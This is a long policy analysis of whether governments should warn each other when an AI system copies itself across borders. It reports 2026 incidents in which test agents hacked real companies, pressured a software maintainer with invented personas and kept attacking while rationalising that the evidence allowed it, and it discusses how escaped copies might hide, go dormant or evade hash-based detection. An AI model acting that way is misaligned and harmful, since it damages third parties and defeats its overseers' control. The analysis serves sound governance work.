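Anthropic notified Irregular and the three companies on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it discovered a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. This incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

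In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up and the models' belief that everything was simulated. In September, it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said that its wish to disclose quickly had weakened its first analysis. Disclosing quickly was probably still the right choice, since the companies needed to know about stolen passwords much sooner than they needed a correct explanation of the model's reasoning.

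The British case was different because the testers had connected the models to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

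One agent in the British tests left accounts and instructions on the software site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In a sense, its work continued after its own run ended, although AISI had started the later agents too.

Meta disclosed the least. On 5 August it confirmed that a model had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Willison quotes a statement in which Meta named the model as Muse Spark and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta did not name the hacked company. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague", though Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective.

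Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during an exercise that Irregular ran. It guessed passwords in one case and found them in a public place in the other two. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

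### Who heard about the attacks, and when

| Tester | When it happened | When somebody noticed | Whom the tester told | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–19 July, with earlier signs from May | 19 July | Hugging Face, by 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the three companies, 27 July | 30 July |
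| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | All affected parties, date not given | September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication, and other affected parties | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given | Not given; Irregular told developers in late July | Not given | 5 August |
| Google | May | Not given; Irregular told developers in late July | The affected companies, date not given | 18 September |

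AISI stopped its agents within about three days of the first unauthorised action, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. In most of these cases, noticing the attack took much longer than telling the victims. Google may be an exception. Its public confirmation came about seven weeks after Irregular alerted developers, but it may have contacted the three companies well before then.

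These are also only the incidents that somebody looked for and chose to disclose. Sabin reports that Irregular was involved in incidents at all four companies. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had counted 44 cases in which agents defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Its staff took part in the inquiry at OpenAI, and it has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

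Anthropic is the most explicit about self-copying. It states that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in the first three incidents, and that all four incidents involved single instances working alone. OpenAI and AISI describe their agents' actions in detail and do not mention any copying of weights. Google's and Meta's statements do not mention it either, though Meta's is so short that the omission is weak evidence.

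None of the five has publicly named a foreign government among those it warned. A government may have heard privately. For most of the incidents, it is unclear which government would have needed a warning, because the testers did not publish where the affected computers were. The British case crossed a border, since agents on a British government system targeted users of GitHub, an American company. AISI told GitHub and worked with it to alert the users, but does not mention in its account telling the United States government.

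At least some officials relied on information that was already public. ThaiCERT's notice of 31 July summarised details that OpenAI had released, including that the agents had affected more organisations than the company first reported. A letter to Meta from US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal "disclosure obligations" for such tests and cited a Reuters article as its source for the hack.

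## Who must be told today when an AI system escapes

No treaty or law written for AI requires one country to warn another that an AI system has escaped. Existing rules instead require the companies that develop the most powerful models to report certain incidents to a regulator. The European Union comes closest to covering the escape itself, because a code that several leading developers have signed explicitly mentions models that take their own weights. In California, a developer usually has to report an incident only after it has injured somebody. New York will use the same test from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting.

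### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, a company that provides such a model must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty also applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market.

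The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining companies on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system that copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing would have caused none of these.

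The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which explains how providers of general-purpose AI can comply, goes further. It sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights";
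- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

"Exfiltration" means taking data out without permission, and the prefix in brackets extends it to a model that takes out its own weights. A company cannot wait for proof that its model was involved, because it must also report if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, what the company has done, and what it thinks the authorities should do. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know and sends updates at least every four weeks. It does not have to explain how to recognise a copy of the model on another computer, which a foreign network operator would need to know most.

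The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta declined. A company that has not signed must still obey Article 55, but its only deadline is "without undue delay". *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

The more natural reading of the Code is that the loss of a model's weights is reportable in itself, even if the escape harms nobody. A company could argue that the five-day deadline applies only if the escape also led to one of the harms in the Act, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention weights. But those harms already have their own deadlines, so under that reading the Code's words about weights would add very little.

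Unreleased models are a bigger gap. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Signatories of the Code promise to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which helps if the company later sells the model in Europe. It is doubtful whether either text covers a model that a company only uses internally, and developers often have stronger models in their laboratories than on sale.

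The AI Office has no duty to pass a report to a country outside the EU. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information, where necessary, with foreign regulators with whom they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

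The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
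- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. It might cover a model that tampers with its developer's security logs while copying itself, but probably not one that finds an unprotected route out and uses it openly. It also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, much as the State of origin is under Article 17.

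The same act's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, under which exfiltration of weights also counts if it damages property. That definition serves only to identify which employees the chapter protects.

A high reporting threshold seems reasonable in general, since large companies deal with attempted intrusions every day and a regulator could not read about all of them. But this is a weak reason to leave out escapes, because a working copy that the developer cannot stop is rare and fairly easy to distinguish from an ordinary security alert. By the time such a copy injures somebody, it may also have made many more copies.

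The 15-day deadline makes more sense if the main purpose is to learn from incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. They also think California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

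Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general "may transmit" reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list. The federal government could tell neighboring Mexico about an incident, but SB 53 does not require California to tell the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary, which omits company names, is due only after 1 January 2027.

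### New York

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that largely rewrote it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to report anything under it yet.

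The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the requirement of death or injury. The deadline is much shorter. Developers must report within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which means they can't delay a report by prolonging the investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

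Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may forward them to "other governmental entities", a phrase the Act does not define. A broad reading would include Canada's cybersecurity agency. The office may consider the need for coordination, but it never has to send a report to anyone. Large developers must also give the office three named contacts for questions from governments, which would be useful to a foreign ministry that obtained the names.

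The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would presumably cover an escaped copy running on a server in the state, even if the developer had never done business there.

The federal government may challenge both the California and New York laws. An executive order directs agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these two could be prime targets.

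### One invented escape under three sets of rules

Heron is an invented model from an invented company in San Francisco. The company has annual revenue of $2 billion, trained Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, sells it in Europe and New York, and has signed the EU Code. On the morning of 7 December 2026, its engineers discover that a Heron agent has copied the model's weights to rented computers in Brazil, where the copy is running and the company cannot stop it.

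Whether the company must report this depends on what else happened. The New York column is based on the same events happening a month later, when the RAISE Act applies.

| What else happened | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing. Heron used a password that an engineer had left in a file. | Report within 5 days | No report | No report |
| Heron falsified the logs that would have shown the copying. | Report within 5 days | Report within 15 days, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
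| The copy disabled a Brazilian hospital's computers, and a patient died. | Report within 5 days for the escape and 10 for the death, or within 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger |
| The copy disabled the hospital's computers, and the company had never released Heron. | Doubtful | As for a released model | As for a released model, if the company developed or ran it partly in New York |

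If Heron only used the password, the AI Office in Brussels should have a report by 12 December, but officials in California, where the escape began, would not have to be told. If Heron had falsified the logs, the California officials might be told by 22 December.

The longest chain in Palisade Research's test added about one copy every 54 minutes. At that pace, a chain would be about 80 copies long after 72 hours, 130 after five days and 400 after 15 days. Real targets would slow it down, but a company that used all of its 15 days to report an escape would still have little chance of helping officials contain it.

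Nobody has to tell Brazil in any of these cases. The AI Office could choose to, and so could the US government if California told it. The most likely warning is probably a telephone call from the company to the Brazilian firm that rents out the computers, because that firm can switch them off.

### Models below the thresholds

The three sets of rules apply to developers of very large models, but a self-copying system does not have to be large. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model at

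6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's longest chain, has 27 billion weights. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure the company gave for an earlier generation of Qwen, the total is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little over half the EU's threshold and about 6% of the American one. To cross the EU's threshold, Alibaba would have needed around 62 trillion tokens.

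SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Someone who downloads a published model, builds an agent with it and loses control of the agent is not a frontier developer, and neither is the company whose computers the agent uses. In California and New York a member of the public may report an incident, so a hosting company that found an unexplained copy of Qwen on its servers could still report it.

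### Bills in Congress

No federal law yet requires developers to report AI escapes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest reporting terms. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the July version, under which unauthorised exfiltration of weights and loss of control would both count as critical safety incidents, even without the death or injury that California requires. Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the same version, interprets it as requiring a federal report within 72 hours when a model escapes from a test environment.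 Heron's quiet escape would therefore have been reportable. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final terms could differ.

The draft it was based on, the Great American AI Act, also required no actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Federal drafters seem to have noticed the weakness in the state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the announcement does not specify which incidents must be reported or how soon. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but warn that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but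 this would not by itself reveal an escape from a laboratory.

Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a narrower bill that would require the US government to pass warnings on. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. This clause covers only Congress, but a similar one could require warnings to foreign governments.

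Passing a reporting law may not quickly establish what must be reported. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the law still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Until Congress acts, the federal government depends largely on what companies choose to tell it. *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that OpenAI had formal incident response plans but found no information on whether Google DeepMind had a framework for reporting serious incidents. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups acknowledged that the companies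 had recently promised more transparency, but objected that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

### Between governments

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI meant to bind states, and countries outside Europe may join. Article 25 requires parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. But they have to do so only "as appropriate", and the article doesn't set a deadline, list what the information must include, or mention emergencies. A government bound by the convention could learn of an escape, decide that sharing the information was not appropriate, and tell nobody. States may also exempt activities that protect national security.

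The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has worked on a common vocabulary that separates an AI "incident", which has caused harm, from a "hazard", which plausibly could. Heron's quiet escape would be a hazard. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. Governments do not have to use the framework, and it does not require them to report to other countries. The OECD also runs a public database of incidents, compiled mainly from news stories, so an escape would normally appear there only after journalists learned of it.

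Government AI institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. They run joint tests of models and compare methods, and in late 2025 they renamed the network to emphasise measurement and evaluation. The network does not require members to warn each other, though staff who already know each other could do so quickly.

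Political interest in anything firmer has weakened since the first AI summits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that international meetings on AI have shifted from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

Cybersecurity rules offer more, at least in Europe. The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires cloud companies, data centres and many other organisations to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident, and to indicate whether it could affect other countries. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must normally inform the other affected states without undue delay. So if a copy of Heron broke into a Dutch data centre and then a German one, the Dutch government could well be legally required to warn Germany.

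That duty is the closest rule now in force to a requirement that states warn each other about an AI escape, but it covers only some escapes. It depends on a report from the victim, who may not notice the intrusion or realise that an AI system was behind it. If the copy rents its computers and pays on time, there may be no cyber incident to report. The duty also does not extend to states outside the EU, such as Brazil.

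Since May 2024, governments elsewhere have been able to use a United Nations directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents. More than a hundred states have named contacts, but taking part and sending warnings are both voluntary.

Customary international law might fill part of the gap. The reasoning in the Corfu Channel case, which concerned Albania's failure to warn ships about a minefield, could apply to a government that knows an escaped system is about to cause serious harm in another country. No court has applied it to AI, and the argument would be much weaker for a copy that has so far done nothing.

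### Proposals for emergency warnings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and Western countries, have come closest to proposing a duty between states. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents, agree on which warning signs require action, and draw up contingency plans. A new international body would bring these authorities together.

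The Venice statement is short and does not define a reportable incident, set a deadline or specify whether a government would have to warn every country or only other members. It shows that Chinese and Western scientists could agree on the principle, but governments have not adopted it.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers the detection, escalation and containment of an emergency. A shared definition of loss of control comes first, because without an agreed threshold for raising the alarm, developers and the officials they call will probably hesitate. RAND therefore recommends that developers and governments agree on these thresholds and procedures before an emergency, and coordinate them internationally.

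A second RAND study from 2025, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways governments could respond if an AI system had already spread around the world: shutting down large parts of the internet, destroying electronics with the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one. All three could themselves do great damage, and none was sure to work. An internet shutdown would also need many governments to cooperate at short notice, and a government that first learned of the escape when asked to disconnect its own country would be unlikely to agree in time.

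## Would a duty like Article 17 work for AI escapes?

A country that learns of an AI escape early may only have to ask a data centre to switch off a few servers. The argument for a duty like Article 17 is that a prompt warning from the State of origin would make this possible. It depends on five claims:

1. An escaped copy can multiply and reach countries that had no say in how anyone built or ran the system.
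2. Somebody in the State of origin learns of the escape before other countries do.
3. An early warning lets those countries do something useful.
4. Lawmakers can write a trigger that officials can apply quickly.
5. The people who know about an escape will report it.

The claims about multiplying and about the trigger hold up fairly well. The claim that somebody in the State of origin will learn of an escape first is true only some of the time. The claim that people will report an escape is the weakest, at least where the warning would have to go to a rival government.

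### What others have borrowed from biosafety

Several authors have looked for ideas in biosafety, mostly in the rules countries set for their own laboratories. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The proposal follows American rules for nuclear power, civil aviation, and life-science research that people could misuse, such as some genetic engineering.

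*Catching bugs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the American programme that controls work with dangerous pathogens. The programme requires a licence at the research stage, but only for high-risk activities, and IAPS considers this a good precedent for licensing AI. Such a licence could also oblige a developer to report the escape of a model it has never sold. IAPS considers it a weakness that the government set up the programme largely in reaction to terrorist incidents and has not used it to anticipate new risks.

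The forum post *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* looks for lessons in the US safety guidance for laboratories that handle dangerous microorganisms, though its author claims no expertise in biosafety. That guidance is mainly advisory, like much of what the Parties to the Cartagena Protocol have written about emergency measures.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an international duty. It contains a checklist for deciding which AI incidents need a response from several countries. Part of the checklist comes from the short list of diseases that governments must always report to the World Health Organization (WHO).

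None of these works uses Article 17 as a model. How well it would suit AI depends largely on how closely an escaped copy resembles an escaped organism.

### Multiplying and crossing borders

A small Qwen model has already copied itself across several borders in a test by Palisade Research. A system that did this outside a test would put at risk people who had never used it and whose governments could not regulate its developer. A country faces the same problem when modified maize spreads into it from a neighbouring country.

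| | Modified organism | AI copy |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A suitable climate, food and often a mate | A powerful enough computer, electricity and usually an internet connection |
| Time to produce another | Weeks for a mosquito, often a year for a crop | Under an hour in Palisade's longest chain |
| Where it is likely to go | A neighbouring country or a trading partner | Wherever it can rent or break into suitable computers |
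| Who controls the place | Often nobody | The computer's owner, who may not know the copy is there |
| Dormant form | Seeds or eggs, sometimes for years | A file of weights, for as long as the disk lasts |
| Reaction to control | May evolve resistance over generations | May change its methods within minutes |

The most helpful difference is that every computer has an owner. Wild carp have no owner who can remove them from a river, but a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, can switch off a customer's machine within minutes once it knows which one to check.

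Unlike a dormant seed, which is also hard to find, an AI system may react to the people searching for it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a system working against human control might leave dormant copies on many devices, or restart itself once defenders relax.

Most escaped copies would probably soon stop running, because a copy needs a suitable chip and somebody will switch it off unless it pays for its computing or stays hidden. Nobody has yet documented an AI escape outside a test. But most maize plants that sprout beside a road die too, and governments still want to know about the escapes that might survive. Past failures are also a poor guide, because AI models are quickly getting better at setting up copies on computers they have hacked.

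### Who learns first

The developer is likely to be the first to know of an escape, because it holds the weights and the records of what its agents did. A foreign cloud company may see only a new paying customer. Two companies did not notice that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them.

But in the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic took months to find its earliest attack. An escaped copy might be even harder for its developer to notice, since it no longer needs the developer's computers.

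Article 17 does not address this problem, because it places no duty on the country that receives the organism. A rule for AI could borrow from the International Health Regulations and require a country that finds a suspicious copy on its servers to tell the developer's government.

Even when the developer is the first to know about an escape, its government may not know, and under Article 17's wording the duty to warn would not yet have begun. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but would start building a channel anyway because it will take time. That is sensible, as long as nobody expects much of the channel until developers have to report escapes quickly.

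Such a duty would be harder still to apply to models with published weights. Suppose a student in Lisbon downloads a Qwen model and builds an agent that copies itself to a server in Morocco. Alibaba, which made Qwen, would have no way of knowing. Under a rule like Article 17, Portugal would be the State of origin because the release happened there. But Portuguese officials would learn of it only if the student confessed or somebody traced the copy back.

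For such models, the duty would work better if it fell on whichever government learns of the escape first. That government could warn the others without establishing where the copy came from, a question investigators never fully settled for the orange petunias. Governments can also find out without anyone confessing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how investigators could use publicly available information to detect AI systems that are out of control.

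### What a warned country could do

If an escaped copy has reached a country, or may do so, officials there could take several emergency measures within hours:

- ask cloud companies to check for the accounts, payment details and network addresses that the copy has used, and to suspend any that match;
- cancel stolen passwords and access keys, so that the copy cannot use them to reach more machines;
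- tell companies to repair the software flaw that the copy exploited;
- search for files that contain the model's weights;
- preserve the contents of an infected machine before switching it off, since its records may show where the next copy went.

These steps cause little disruption compared with what might follow. Gruetzemacher arranges measures by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, the next group includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and the harshest includes cutting electricity. The framework deals with catastrophes, and one quiet copy is not a catastrophe. But a country that hears while there are only two copies can probably keep to the mildest measures, which may not be enough once there are two thousand.

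A warning can also help without leading anyone to every copy. Suppose each copy makes 40 attempts to spread before somebody shuts it down, and 6% succeed. It then leaves 2.4 new copies on average, and the number grows. If cloud companies find each copy in half the time, it makes only 20 attempts and leaves 1.2. If companies also repair enough machines to halve the success rate, it leaves

20 × 0.03 = 0.6

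copies, and the number falls. Neither measure would be enough by itself in this example, since either alone leaves 1.2. Dormant copies are the main exception, because they make no attempts that anyone could notice.

Officials need the authority and staff to take these steps. The Future Society's *AI security policy* points out that "reporting is not response", and that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A warning may achieve little if the ministry that receives it has no power to instruct a data centre.

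The duty to consult would be particularly useful for AI escapes because the State of origin cannot lawfully switch off a server in another country, though its cyber agency might be able to break in and delete the copy. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a system established worldwide will take either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. A call between the two governments would be much safer than an unannounced attack on a foreign data centre, which the host country could easily mistake for an act of hostility.

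### What could serve as a reference sample

For AI, the simplest equivalent of a reference sample is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from it, so a developer can share the hash without revealing the model.

The weakness is that changing a single weight changes the hash of the whole file. Developers can partly get around this by dividing the file into blocks and giving each its own hash. A 54-gigabyte model contains 13,500 blocks of four megabytes, each holding two million weights. If a copy alters one weight in a million at random, the chance that a given block stays the same is

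(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ 13.5%

where *n* is two million. About 1,800 blocks would still match, which is more than enough to identify the model. But if the copy stores its weights less precisely, as people often do to save memory, practically every block changes and the search finds nothing.

Investigators could then ask the suspected copy a set of unusual questions and compare its answers with the original's. This can work even if the file looks different, though further training may change the answers. The developer also has to keep the questions secret so that the system cannot prepare for them.

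The closest equivalent to the frozen carp tissue, which helps a laboratory recognise other fish, would be the model's weights. A developer will not want to send those to a foreign government, because they are the entire product. The developer could instead run a matching service, to which a foreign laboratory sends hashes or answers from a suspected copy, but the laboratory would have to trust the result. If the weights are already published, the laboratory can download the original and make the comparison itself.

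These methods help only once somebody has access to the right machine. Cloud companies generally do not read what customers store on rented computers, and the customer may have encrypted it. So the network addresses and payment details in a warning will often be more useful at first than a perfect way of recognising the weights.

### Copies that move in minutes

Sending a small model to another country can take less than ten minutes, and Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. A notice might be out of date by the time officials had agreed on its wording. They also could not list the countries at risk, because a copy does not have to pass through a neighbouring country first.

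States could easily solve the problem with the list by warning every other country, much as EU members must already warn each other about dangerous escaped organisms. For AI, one organisation could receive the notice and send it on, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does after a nuclear accident. Chatham House, the London research institute, suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. It also suggests that organisations can adopt these protocols without waiting for states to agree a treaty.

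Speed is a more serious problem, but moving the file is only one step. The copy also has to find a machine with a suitable chip, get into it and start running there, and each step of Palisade's chain took most of an hour. Governments and companies can save time by agreeing on the response beforehand. A cloud company could, for instance, automatically suspend any new account that matched a warning and have a person review it within the hour. A wrong suspension would annoy a customer but be easy to reverse. But people should still decide whether to cut off a hospital or a power station, even if that takes longer.

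If a system could spread to thousands of machines in minutes, a warning between governments would come too late to contain it. The warning might still help countries protect particular targets, but only if the defences were already in place.

### A trigger that officials can apply

Article 17's harm threshold would work badly for AI. An expert who knows an organism and the wildlife across the border can make a reasonable guess at the harm, but nobody can do so for an AI copy that has done nothing yet and might do almost anything a computer user can do. A government that waited for evidence of likely harm would often get none until the harm happened.

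Gomez and colleagues avoid this by making some events reportable even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Officials apply the checklist's eight criteria in order, and an incident calls for international coordination if someone has taken weights without permission or the developer has lost control of a model. They consider such early triggers justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

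An escape clearly meets the conditions about time and visibility. It is much less clear whether it makes severe harm probable, particularly for a small model that many people already use. The better argument for an early trigger is that a false alarm would usually do little harm, while a missed escape could do a great deal. This would justify a warning even if most escapes were harmless.

Gomez and colleagues tried the checklist on ten incidents, including an espionage campaign and a wave of deepfakes, but none involved a model copying itself. The checklist could also miss some escapes because it excludes incidents in fields that existing law exempts. It excluded a case of military targeting for this reason, and it could exclude an escape from a military laboratory before anyone reached the criterion about loss of control.

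A trigger can also be too narrow if it covers only large emergencies. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They list loss of control among the risks their channel should cover, but officials could easily decide that a single copy running on a rented server without obvious harm does not need such a response.

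For escapes, a test with two conditions would probably be enough: a working copy is running, or probably running, on a computer where it should not be, and nobody responsible for the system can stop it. Officials could usually check both within hours. The countries at risk need the same warning whether the model moved itself or a thief moved it, so deciding who is to blame can wait. The second condition would exclude most ordinary misbehaviour. The 2026 attacks would not have met it because the testers could still switch off their models, though the victims still needed a separate warning.

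### Secrets, attackers and the escaped system itself

A useful notice describes how the copy got out. If other companies have the same security flaw, criminals could use the description to exploit it before those companies fix it. The notice might also reveal how a developer protects its weights, which competitors and spies would like to know.

People who find a security flaw in software usually tell its maker first and publish the details once a fix is available. A notice about an escape could similarly limit who receives which details. The public would learn that an escape had happened, when it happened and whom to contact. Cloud companies and cyber agencies would receive the addresses and hashes, and only the software's maker would need a full account of the flaw. Some of the restricted information would probably leak if nearly two hundred governments received it, so it should include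 only what they need for the search.

AI escapes create a reason for secrecy that doesn't exist in biosafety. An escaped AI system with an internet connection might read a public register like the Biosafety Clearing-House, learn which addresses the defenders were checking and move to others. The detailed part of the notice should therefore stay off the public register at least until the first search is over.

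### Warning a rival

When OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had attacked other companies, both told those companies within about three days. This is mildly encouraging, but the companies were customers or potential partners, unlike a rival government. A developer may also fear that reporting an escape will lead to fines and lawsuits. Gomez and colleagues cite international aviation rules, under which investigators look into near misses without assigning blame. Lawmakers could offer similar protection to developers that report an escape promptly, while keeping penalties for those that hide one.

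Governments have their own reasons to stay silent, as South Africa found when other countries restricted travel from it after it reported the Omicron variant. The clearest test would be a warning between the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable models. China might take an American warning as proof that American laboratories are insecure. It might also suspect that the escape was a cover story for a deliberate cyberattack, or that a request to search its servers was a pretext for spying on them.

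Another problem arises if the model is more capable than anything the rival has. The warning would reveal that a working copy is on a server in the rival's territory, and the rival's government would be strongly tempted to keep it. Lowland had no comparable reason to want Upland's carp. This concern is plausible given recent disputes over copying. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

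No rule can remove this temptation entirely. The developer could first ask the cloud company to delete the copy, and the government could send its warning shortly afterwards, but this works only if the cloud company is willing and able to act without its own government. The government still has reason to warn, because the rival may find the copy without help and a copy that nobody controls endangers both countries. If the model's weights are already public, a warning doesn't create a risk that the rival will steal them.

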